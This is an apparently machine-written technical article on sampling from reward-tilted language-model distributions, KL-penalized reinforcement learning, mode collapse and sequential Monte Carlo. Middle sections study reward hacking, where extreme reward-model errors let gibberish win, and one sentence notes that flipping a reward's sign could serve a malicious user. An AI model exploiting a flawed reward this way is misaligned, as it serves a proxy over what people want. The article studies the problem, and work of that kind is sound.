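# Aligning language models by probabilistic inference: tilted distributions, sequential Monte Carlo and the limits of reweighting

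## Steering a language model by reweighting its probabilities

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible text. It works one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process until the text ends. A model trained on a large body of writing produces text that resembles that writing, including things its users don't want, such as insults, wrong answers and code that does not run.

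One approach to aligning a language model with what people want takes the trained model as a fixed starting point. It multiplies the probability of each text by a score for how desirable the text is, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and samples from the resulting distribution. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes much existing practice in this way, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), automated red-teaming (a deliberate search for a model's bad outputs) and filling gaps in a text. The new distribution can be written in one line of algebra, but sampling from it is hard, as an example with texts of only two tokens can show.

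### The probability of a whole text

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

p0(x1 x2 … xn) = p0(x1) · p0(x2 | x1) · … · p0(xn | x1 … xn−1)

The vertical bar means "given", and p0 is the base model, the fixed language model that supplies the probabilities. If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the text has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. If there is a prompt, every factor is also conditioned on it, though the notation usually omits it.

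A complete text ends with a special end marker, whose probability belongs in the product. Without it, the product is the probability that a text begins with these tokens, however it continues, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Because the next-token probabilities sum to one at each step, the probabilities of all complete texts normally sum to one too. However, *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) mentions that some next-token rules leave part of the probability on texts that never end. A maximum length, such as the one Zhao and colleagues impose, removes this problem.

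Drawing a text from p0 and calculating the probability of a given text under p0 therefore take little compute. Neither requires looking at any other text.

### The potential and the target distribution

A potential, φ, gives every whole text a score of zero or more. The target distribution, σ, combines it with the base model:

σ(text) = p0(text) φ(text) / Z

The normalizing constant Z is the sum of p0(text) φ(text) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the target probabilities sum to one. Z must be positive and finite, and Loula and colleagues note that it is always finite if the potential has an upper limit. Each prompt has its own Z. The target distribution σ has several names. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) calls it the "tilted distribution", and Loula and colleagues call it a "global product of experts". Others call it the "posterior" because the formula has the shape of Bayes'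 rule, with the base model as the prior and the potential as the likelihood.

In the simplest case, φ is 1 for permitted texts and 0 for all others. The target is then the base model conditioned on the constraint, and any two permitted texts keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the base model. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to distinguish proper conditioning from merely satisfying a constraint. A program that printed the same grammatical sentence every time would satisfy a grammar but discard nearly everything the base model had learned about which sentences are plausible.

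For such a constraint, Z is also the probability that a text drawn from the base model is permitted. The most obvious exact sampler, rejection sampling, draws complete texts from p0 and discards the forbidden ones, so it needs 1/Z draws on average for each text it keeps. When Z is a half, that is only two draws, but Z can be far smaller. Zhao and colleagues took a small model trained on children's stories and asked for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. For this task, rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws.

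The same formula can express quite different goals. A preference reward r, usually the output of a second model trained on human judgements, becomes the potential exp(r/β), where β sets how much the reward counts. At β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies a text's probability relative to another's by about 2.7; at β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the highest-scoring texts take most of the probability. (Zhao and colleagues write exp(βr), so a large β in their paper corresponds to a small one here.) The same target is also the optimum of a common form of reinforcement learning. The reward need not measure something good. Reversing its sign makes the target favour the texts people like least, which red-teamers want and, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a malicious user with access to the model might want too.

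A grammar becomes a potential that is 1 if the whole text parses, say as a valid database query, and 0 if it does not. Similarly, a correctness check scores a program 1 if it passes its test cases and 0 if it fails. Where no mechanical check exists, the score can be a verifier model's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats step-by-step reasoning as sampling from a target distribution of this type, where the score comes from either a human preference model or a verifiable reward.

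Infilling looks less like scoring, because the task is to write a missing middle between a given beginning and a given end. Here the base model supplies the potential itself:

φ(middle) = p0(end | beginning, middle)

A middle's score is the probability that the given end follows it. Multiplying this score by the probability of the middle given the beginning gives the probability of middle and end together, which is the right quantity for comparing middles. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to templates with several gaps.

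Potentials can also be combined by multiplying them. For example, one potential can test whether a query parses, another whether it runs without error, and a third can be a reviewer model's score. A query that gets a zero from any of them is excluded.

### A two-token example

Suppose every text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the second token is x with probability 0.99 or y with probability 0.01. After B, x and y each have probability 0.5. The constraint forbids only the text Ax.

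| Text | Base probability | Potential | Product | Target | Sampler that only avoids dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ay | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 1 | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Bx | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 45.9% | 5% |
| By | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 45.9% | 5% |

The products sum to Z = 0.109, so the base model breaks the rule about nine times in ten, and rejection sampling needs roughly nine draws per permitted text. Dividing each product by 0.109 gives the target column.

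The last column shows the results for a sampler that builds the text from left to right and, at each step, removes any token that cannot lead to a permitted text. It removes nothing at the first step, because A can still lead to Ay, and B can lead to Bx or By. It therefore draws A with the base model's probability of 0.9. After A, x would complete the forbidden text, so the sampler removes x, and the probability of y rises from 0.01 to 1. The sampler therefore produces Ay with probability 0.9.

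This sampler never breaks the rule and never gets stuck, and its distribution is still badly wrong. In the base model Bx is between five and six times as likely as Ay. The target keeps that ratio, while the sampler makes Ay eighteen times as likely as Bx. The mistake happens at the first token, before the constraint has excluded anything. Of the texts that begin with A, the base model completes only one in a hundred in a permitted way; of those that begin with B, all. A correct sampler has to count this at once:

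- A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- B: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Rescaled, these give A a probability of 8.3% and B one of 91.7%.

The same calculation works at every step of a text of any length. The correct probability of a next token is proportional to its base probability times the average potential of the completions that could follow it, weighted by their probability under the base model. Loula and colleagues call this average the expected future potential and observe that a left-to-right sampler that uses it samples exactly from the target distribution. The sampler in the last column differs from the correct one only in that it checks whether any permitted completion exists instead of computing the total probability of the permitted completions.

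Token masking, which enforces a rule by removing forbidden tokens one step at a time, leads to the same mistake in real models. Lew and colleagues gave a model the opening "The Fed says" and forbade words of more than five letters. One output got stuck at "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every token was allowed when the sampler drew it, but the likely way to finish the last word was forbidden, much as x is after A.

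### Why the sum over futures is out of reach

In the example, the future of A consists of two tokens, so we can add up their contributions by hand. Lipkin and colleagues note that the vocabularies of current models often exceed 100,000 tokens. With 100,000 choices at each position, a continuation of only twenty tokens has 10^100 possibilities. Even very simple requests run into this problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love", which requires summing over every sequence that could come before that word.

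A sum with a huge number of terms can sometimes be computed with a shortcut. In a Markov model, the next token depends only on a bounded summary of the past, such as the previous two tokens. All beginnings with the same summary therefore have the same probabilities for what follows, so an algorithm can compute these once for each summary and reuse them. This is called dynamic programming. It does not generally work for a large language model, because the probabilities of the next token may depend on all the previous tokens.

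Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no general shortcut is to be expected. Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a language model. Take a formula in m variables, each of which can be true or false. The model first writes m random bits, one for each variable. If these values satisfy the formula, the model ends the text at once; if they do not, it writes one more symbol and then ends. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, since checking a given set of values against a formula is quick. Now impose about the mildest constraint there is, that the text have exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end marker. The model meets it precisely when the bits satisfy the formula, so

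Z = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m

Anyone who could compute Z exactly could count the solutions of any logical formula. This counting problem is #P-complete, and computer scientists believe it has no efficient algorithm.

In this proof the constraint is trivial and the difficulty comes from the model, but it can also come from the constraint. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that even when the base model is as simple as fair coin flips, some constraints are quick to check on a finished text but NP-hard to generate for. Training a new model does not always solve the problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers texts that state a logic problem and then propose a solution, with a filter that keeps only the correct ones. A next-token model that produced exactly the texts that pass would have to give a problem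 statement positive probability if and only if the problem had a solution. Computing that probability would quickly determine whether the problem was solvable, which would contradict the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP.

These worst-case results concern models and constraints built to be difficult, so they do not establish that a particular trained model is hard to condition on a particular grammar. Some constraints are easy for any model. As Pachet and Roy remark, one can fix the beginning of a text by starting from it. Approximation is often feasible too. A thousand draws from the two-token model would contain about 109 permitted texts, enough for a reasonable estimate of Z. But if only one text in a billion were permitted, a thousand draws would almost certainly contain none.

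### KL divergence and support

Since most methods reach the target only approximately, one needs a measure of how far a sampler's distribution q lies from σ. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over texts from the first:

KL(q ‖ p) = sum over texts of q(text) · log [q(text) / p(text)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a 0/1 constraint, every permitted text has a target probability 1/Z times its base probability, so the divergence of the target from the base model is KL(σ ‖ p0) = −log Z, which is about 2.2 in the two-token example with natural logarithms. Lipkin and colleagues use this identity for a single next token, and the algebra is the same for whole texts. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p0 ‖ σ), is infinite in the example because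 the base model often produces Ax, which has zero probability under the target.

The support of a distribution is the set of texts to which it gives more than zero probability. Reweighting only multiplies the base probabilities, so a text with base probability zero keeps probability zero under any potential. In the example, the target's support is Ay, Bx and By. The sampler that avoids dead ends has the same support but produces these texts with the wrong frequencies, and checking that its outputs are all permitted would never reveal this error.

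### Ways around the missing sum

There are several ways to sample from the target, at least approximately. One is to draw candidates from a distribution that is easy to sample from and weight each by its probability under the target relative to that distribution. Another is to estimate the expected future potential of a partial text and use the estimate to choose tokens or drop unpromising drafts. A Markov chain starts from a complete text and revises it by random steps. It needs only ratios of target probabilities, in which the normalizing constant Z cancels. It is also possible to look ahead with a simpler model, for which the sum over possible continuations can be computed exactly, while the large model handles the wording. Finally, one can do the extra computation in advance by training a new model whose ordinary next-token sampling comes close to the target.

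## Sampling in proportion to reward, and maximizing it

Most developers who align a language model do not set out to sample from a target distribution. They use reinforcement learning: the model writes replies, a reward function scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. To keep the result close to the base model, they usually subtract a penalty. Training then maximizes

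(average reward under q) − β KL(q ‖ p0)

where q is the trained model's distribution over texts and β is the price of moving away from p0. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum of this objective is the tilted distribution σ.

### From penalized reward to the target distribution

For a reward r, the target is σ = p0 · exp(r/β) / Z, so log σ = log p0 + r/β − log Z. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

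KL(q ‖ σ) = KL(q ‖ p0) − (average reward under q)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging, we get

(average reward under q) − β KL(q ‖ p0) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ σ)

Z does not depend on q, so the highest possible value is β log Z. Only q = σ reaches it, and any other model falls short by β KL(q ‖ σ).

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves σ unchanged, so one can assume that no reward exceeds zero. Then exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that a text is acceptable. Under this interpretation, σ is the distribution of texts given that they are acceptable, and training with the penalty is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest one.

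Without the penalty, the objective no longer includes the base model. If a single text has the highest reward, the optimal model always produces it. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If several texts tie for the highest reward, every distribution over them is optimal. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always repeats one correct answer then scores as well as one that gives all of them.

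### The role of β

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. The best one is rare under the base model.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.25 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Second | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Third | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1 |

At β = 1, a model that always gives the third reply has a reward of 3 and a penalty of −log 0.01, or about 4.6, for a total of −1.6. The base model scores 0.32, and the target scores the maximum, log Z ≈ 0.52. At β = 0.25, the penalty for always giving the third reply falls to 1.15. That model now scores 1.849, against 1.851 for the target, so sampling from the target is almost the same as maximizing the reward.

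*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that, for each value of β, the target also has the highest average reward of any distribution that diverges no more than it does from the base model. At β = 1, the target has an average reward of 0.82 and a divergence of 0.30.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two texts a and b under the target. Z cancels, which leaves

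log [σ(a)/σ(b)] = log [p0(a)/p0(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Under the base model, the third reply is 29 times less likely than the second, but its reward is two points higher. The two are equally likely under the tilted distribution when β = 2/log 29, about 0.59. At larger β the second reply is more likely, because the difference in base probability outweighs the difference in reward, and at smaller β the third is more likely.

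If two texts have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the target as under the base model, whatever β is. So when a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, the correct answers keep their relative probabilities. In the two-token example, suppose permitted texts earn 1 and the forbidden one earns 0. Permitted texts have a total probability of 10.9% under the base model, 25% under the target at β = 1 and 90% at β ≈ 0.23. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the base model conditioned on the constraint. At exactly zero, this distribution and a model that writes only By score equally well.

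The same β can therefore have very different effects on different models. Dymetman calculates that a base model that is right half the time needs β ≈ 0.45 to be right 90% of the time, about twice the value needed by a model that is right a tenth of the time. He suggests choosing the desired share of correct outputs and calculating β from it.

### Why training can miss the target

A shared optimum does not guarantee that training reaches it. A model q falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to KL(q ‖ σ), which averages only over texts that q produces. Suppose σ divides nearly all its probability equally between two texts. One model produces only the first text, and its divergence is log 2, about 0.69. Another produces both equally often but puts a tenth of its probability on a third text, which has probability one in a billion under σ. Its divergence is about 1.75, so the training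 objective ranks it lower, although it still produces both likely texts. The opposite divergence, KL(σ ‖ q), is infinite for the first model and about 0.1 for the second.

Statisticians call KL(q ‖ σ) mode-seeking because minimizing it tends to produce a q that covers some modes (peaks) of σ well and misses others. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that this happens only when q cannot match σ exactly. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, it covered only one. A flexible distribution fitted with the same divergence covered both.

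Dymetman built a small example in which the restriction causes the problem. Texts have three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a text is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it can't look back at the first, but it can still be correct by repeating a single token. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The base model conditioned on correctness gives about 49% to the other six correct texts. At very small β, the total variation distance between the trained model and that conditioned distribution (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event) was about 0.67. Another model with the same restriction came within about 0.37, but it was correct less often, and when β is small the objective gives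 correctness far more weight than anything else.

When Dymetman removed the restriction and let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the target, but training still collapsed at small β. Early steps towards more correct answers concentrated the model on a few texts before it came near the target. Starting from a model trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) traces such behaviour to the training gradient, whose reward term is proportional to 1/β, so training at small β is close to plain reward maximization.

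GX-Chen and colleagues go further and argue that even perfect training can lose diversity, because the target itself is often concentrated. They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, if two texts are equally probable under the base model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the target makes one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum gives every option a positive probability if the base model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But this doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because a positive probability can be as small as 10^−43, and no user will ever see a text that unlikely.

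GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty settled on a single answer. Most chose 1, which the base model already favoured. Because the rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's ratio and also favours 1, so the runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached it. The team then raised the rewards of rarer correct answers by just enough to offset their lower base probability, and many runs produced both numbers about equally often. This remedy changes the target and discards the base model's information about which correct answers are more plausible.

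Such losses also occur on reasoning tasks. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and found that it declined after training with the usual penalty and after training with none. One response is to minimize the opposite divergence. This is different from only reversing the penalty, to KL(p0 ‖ q). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a model trained with the reversed penalty can still collapse onto one strategy if the reward gap is large relative to β.

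The usual penalty preserved some diversity in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) but lowered training accuracy. Without the penalty, diversity kept falling. But a fall in diversity is not always bad. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) observes that a model's outputs also become less varied when it stops making mistakes, so the relevant measure is variety among correct answers.

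### Which goal to prefer

Korbak and colleagues argue for treating alignment as inference, partly because this separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. If a model behaves badly, its developers can ask whether they specified the wrong distribution or failed to approximate the right one. Using the base model as a prior is also a principled way to keep its knowledge of grammar, facts and the many ways to say something. A full distribution also allows a system to measure its own uncertainty, or to sample many answers and choose the most common.

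Their boldest claim is that penalized reinforcement learning succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. They note that maximizing reward alone degrades a model, while other methods that minimize a divergence work without reinforcement learning. The later findings on diversity weaken the practical side of this argument, since a model trained with the penalty can still end up far from the posterior it supposedly approximates.

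The simplest argument for maximizing is that many users want one good answer. In the table, sampling at β = 1 gives the best reply only 12% of the time, so someone who asks once will usually get a worse one. Korbak and colleagues concede that this argument could apply to translation or summarization. Mathematics is an even clearer case. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared KL penalties in the two directions on a small model and got better results with KL(q ‖ p0). It suggests this was probably because the other direction kept more randomness than mathematical reasoning needs. A sampler that comes closer to its target is also not necessarily more accurate.

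Staying near the base model is also a poor choice if that model is weak. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* finds that the penalty for moving away from it can then hinder learning. How far to maximize the reward also depends on how good the reward is. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training without the penalty went badly with an ordinary reward model. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic, so that it avoids overrating unfamiliar replies, the penalty was unnecessary and even excluded some good models.

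The remaining argument for sampling is safety. A reward model makes errors, and maximizing its score may select the text it overrates most. Sampling at moderate β spreads probability across texts and gives little to those that are improbable under the base model. How well this works depends on how large the reward model's errors can be.

### When a few texts are hugely overrated

The example could also include a fourth reply, a worthless string of gibberish with a base probability of one in a billion. If the reward model mistakenly gives it 20 points, its contribution to Z at β = 1 is 10^−9 × exp(20), or 0.49, and its target probability is 22%. At 30 points it contributes about 10,700, compared with 1.7 for the three real replies together, so its target probability rises to 99.98%. An exact sampler would reproduce this error. A cruder sampler that drew a thousand candidates from the base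 model and reweighted them would be safer, because the gibberish would almost certainly not be among them.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this problem for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The average of exp(r/β) under the base model is then infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and the target does not exist. A real model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum, but a tail that looks heavy over a wide enough range causes much the same problem.

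Their paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. The construction moves a tiny amount of probability to texts with extreme rewards. For instance, if the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, it exceeds a million with probability 10^−18. A model that writes a text scoring above a million once in 50,000 replies, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains at least about 20 points of average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.0006. If the extreme scores are errors, its replies are no better than the base model's.

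The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they prove that keeping only texts above a reward threshold also fails, because the average true quality of those texts returns to that of the base model as the threshold rises.

Their 2024 experiments were somewhat reassuring about the reward models of the time. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that used the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its replies would have a divergence of about 13 from Llama but gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out worse cases.

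Light tails don't guarantee that stronger optimization improves true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can grow without limit as β shrinks if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. In practice the error probably depends on quality, and Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but strong selection yields no improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a toy case with a bounded reward in which tilting raises true quality up to a certain strength and lowers it beyond that.

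A bound on the reward limits how severe this failure can be. If rewards span a range R, tilting can multiply a text's probability by at most exp(R/β). With rewards between 0 and 3 and β = 1, that is a factor of 20, and the gibberish's probability stays below one in forty million. This protection weakens quickly as β falls. To become as likely as the third reply, the gibberish would need to score about 16 points higher at β = 1, but only about 1.6 points higher at β = 0.1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead proposes a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which replaces the exponential in the tilt with a truncated power of the reward and so limits the influence of extreme scores.

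Clipping the reward can itself misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

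## Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo on text

The sampler that only avoids dead ends produces Ay far too often. But since we know the probability with which it produces each text, we can correct for the error afterwards. This is the idea of importance sampling. It draws complete texts from any convenient distribution q, the proposal, and gives each text an importance weight:

w(text) = p0(text) φ(text) / q(text)

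With the dead-end-avoiding sampler as the proposal, Ay has a weight of 0.009/0.9 = 0.01, while Bx and By each have a weight of 0.05/0.05 = 1. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, which is Z. The average weight equals Z for any proposal q that can produce every text in the target's support, because averaging over texts from q multiplies each weight by q(text), which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of p0(text) φ(text). The mean weight of K draws is therefore an unbiased estimate of Z, meaning that it averages to Z over many repetitions, however small K is.

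To return a single text, the sampler picks one of the K draws with probability proportional to its weight. This does not require Z, because dividing every weight by the same number leaves their proportions unchanged. With K = 1 the weight has no effect, so the output follows the proposal q. As K grows, the output's distribution approaches the target σ. Zhao and colleagues note that the speed of this convergence depends on how well the proposal matches the target. If q were equal to σ, every weight would equal Z and one draw would be enough.

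### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the necessary and sufficient number of samples is roughly

exp(KL(σ ‖ q))

More precisely, exp(KL + t) samples give a small error when t is large, and exp(KL − t) samples are likely to be too few. Both claims assume that log(σ/q) stays close to its average for most texts drawn from σ. The bounds are loose, so the formula indicates only the rough order of magnitude.

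For a 0/1 constraint with the base model as the proposal, exp(KL) equals 1/Z, which is the average number of draws rejection sampling needs.

Long texts are a problem because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. The divergence for whole texts is the sum of the divergences between next-token distributions, each averaged over beginnings drawn from σ. Suppose the proposal differs from the target by 0.01 nats per token, where nats are the units of divergence for natural logarithms. This is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, so importance sampling needs about e^10, or 22,000, complete texts. At 0.05 nats per token, which corresponds to a coin that lands heads about 66% of the time, it needs e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

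Greater length does not by itself increase the divergence between the target and the base model. If one base-model text in 22,000 satisfies a constraint, the divergence is 10 nats whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. The divergence grows with length when the target differs slightly from the base model at every token, as it might if the target favors a particular style.

Another common way to choose the sample size is to use the variance of the weights. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, use ρ, the average of σ(text)/q(text) over texts drawn from σ. They show that importance sampling has a small mean squared error for every bounded quantity if the number of samples is much larger than ρ. ρ is never smaller than exp(KL) and can be far larger. In one of the examples from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the proposal tosses a fair coin 100 times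 and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 samples by the KL rule and about 2.8 million by the variance. The difference comes from samples with enormous weights, which dominate the variance but hardly ever appear. For this reason, Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but too strict as a requirement.

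In practice nobody knows either number in advance, so practitioners calculate the effective sample size from the weights they have:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals N if all N weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single sample has nearly all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that it is approximately N/ρ. A low value is a reliable warning, but a high value guarantees little, because the formula only covers texts that the proposal produced. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case in which the proposal is uniform over a large number of points and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. With a million points, a thousand draws will almost certainly miss that point. All the others have equal weights, so the effective sample size will be 1,000, the maximum. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend a different diagnostic,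 the average share of the total weight that belongs to the heaviest sample, but acknowledge that it also fails in this example.

### Extending, weighting and resampling

Importance sampling uses as much computation on a draft that went wrong in its first sentence as on one that is going well. Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, reallocates computation among drafts while they are still being generated. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) dates the method to the early 1990s, when statisticians developed it to estimate the changing state of a system from incoming data.

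The algorithm maintains K partial texts, or particles. It also needs a score for unfinished texts. This is the twist function ψ, an estimate of a partial text's expected future potential. Multiplying it by the base model's probability gives an intermediate target for each length t:

πt(x1 … xt) ∝ p0(x1 … xt) ψ(x1 … xt)

At full length φ replaces ψ, so the last target is σ. The empty text has ψ = 1, and each round then has three steps:

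1. Extend: draw a next token for every particle from the proposal q.
2. Weight: give each particle the incremental weight w = [p0(new token | text so far) / q(new token | text so far)] × [ψ(text with the new token) / ψ(text so far)].
3. Resample: draw K particles from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Some particles disappear and others continue as several copies, all with equal weight.

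The rounds continue until the texts are complete, and the sampler then picks one with probability proportional to its final weight. The ratio of the two ψ values adjusts a particle's weight according to how the latest token changed its prospects. Without the division, a promising beginning would be counted again at every step.

Sequential Monte Carlo can require far less generated text than rejection sampling. Suppose a text has fifty sentences, each of which passes a check with probability one half, whatever came before. Rejection sampling would need 2^50 complete texts on average, about 10^15. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles applies the check after each sentence and resamples, replacing the particles that fail with copies of those that pass. A run breaks down only if all ten particles fail at once, which has a probability of 1/1,024 per sentence, so about 95% of runs reach the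 end, after writing 500 sentences in total.

This works because the check gives useful information early. If only the finished text can be scored, ψ has to be 1 until the end. With the base model as the proposal, every weight before the last is then also 1, so resampling only deletes and duplicates particles at random. Such a sampler has no advantage over importance sampling. A later section explains how to learn a better ψ.

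### The estimate of Z

Sequential Monte Carlo also estimates the normalizing constant. It averages the K weights at each step and multiplies the averages together:

Ẑ = (mean weight at step 1) × (mean weight at step 2) × … × (mean weight at the last step)

In the fifty-sentence example, the estimate is the product of the fractions of particles that passed each check. It is unbiased for any choice of intermediate targets, as Zhao and colleagues explain, provided that neither ψ nor the proposal assigns zero to a beginning that has positive probability under the target.

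To see why, consider one resampling step. Let particle i have weight wi, and let hi be the average product of the weights it would collect if it continued alone to the end. After resampling, a randomly chosen particle has an average future value of

(sum of wi hi) / (sum of wi)

The estimate multiplies this by the mean weight, (sum of wi)/K. The sum of the weights cancels, which leaves the mean of wi hi, the same value as without resampling. Applying this argument at every step, working backwards from the end, shows that resampling never changes the average of Ẑ, which is Z, as in ordinary importance sampling. The intermediate scores don't affect this average either, because each ψ appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, and so cancels.

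*Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) notes that this result holds for any number of particles if the resampling scheme is unbiased, meaning that each particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight. A poor ψ can still make the estimate vary widely between runs. An unbiased Ẑ also doesn't guarantee that the sampler's text follows σ exactly. A later section covers how many particles that takes.

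### Ten particles with perfect foresight

In the two-token example, the ideal twist function is ψ(A) = 0.01 and ψ(B) = 1. Ten particles draw their first token from the base model and their second from the tokens that the constraint still permits. After the first token, each particle that drew A has a weight of 0.01 and each that drew B has a weight of 1. The second weights are all 1 because the first weights already account for the constraint.

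The most common outcome is nine A's and one B, and the method handles it correctly. The weights sum to 1.09 and the effective sample size is 1.09²/1.0009, or 1.19, so the one B has almost all the weight. After resampling, each of the ten places holds a copy of B with probability 1/1.09 = 91.7%, which is exactly the target's share of texts that begin with B. The method then samples x or y independently for each copy.

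However, with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, no particle draws B. Every weight is then 0.01, the effective sample size is at its maximum of 10, and resampling can only make more copies of A. All ten texts end up as Ay, and the run estimates Z as 0.01, less than a tenth of its true value. Other runs average about 0.16, which makes the estimate unbiased overall. Across all possible runs, the sampler returns Ay 39% of the time, which is much better than the 90% for the sampler that only avoids dead ends but still far from the target's 8.3%.

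The twist function was exact in this example, so the problem is the proposal, which draws B too rarely. Using 44 particles reduces the chance of missing B to 1%. Alternatively, the proposal can use the twist function, as the correct left-to-right sampler does. Every particle then has a weight of 0.109, so one particle is enough.

### Degenerate weights and lost lineages

One way particle methods can fail is weight degeneracy, in which one particle has nearly all the weight and the others contribute almost nothing. Naesseth and colleagues illustrate this with five particles in a simple statistical model without resampling. After six steps, one particle has nearly all the weight. They note that the variance of importance sampling generally grows exponentially with sequence length.

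Resampling evens out the weights but can cause particle collapse, in which all the surviving particles descend from the same early partial text. In the fifty-sentence example, the ten finished texts will almost certainly share their first sentence. This does little harm if the user wants only one text and the early scores were accurate. But if the shared sentence contains a mistake that the scores did not reflect, all ten texts contain it. The ten texts also vary much less than independent samples from the target would.

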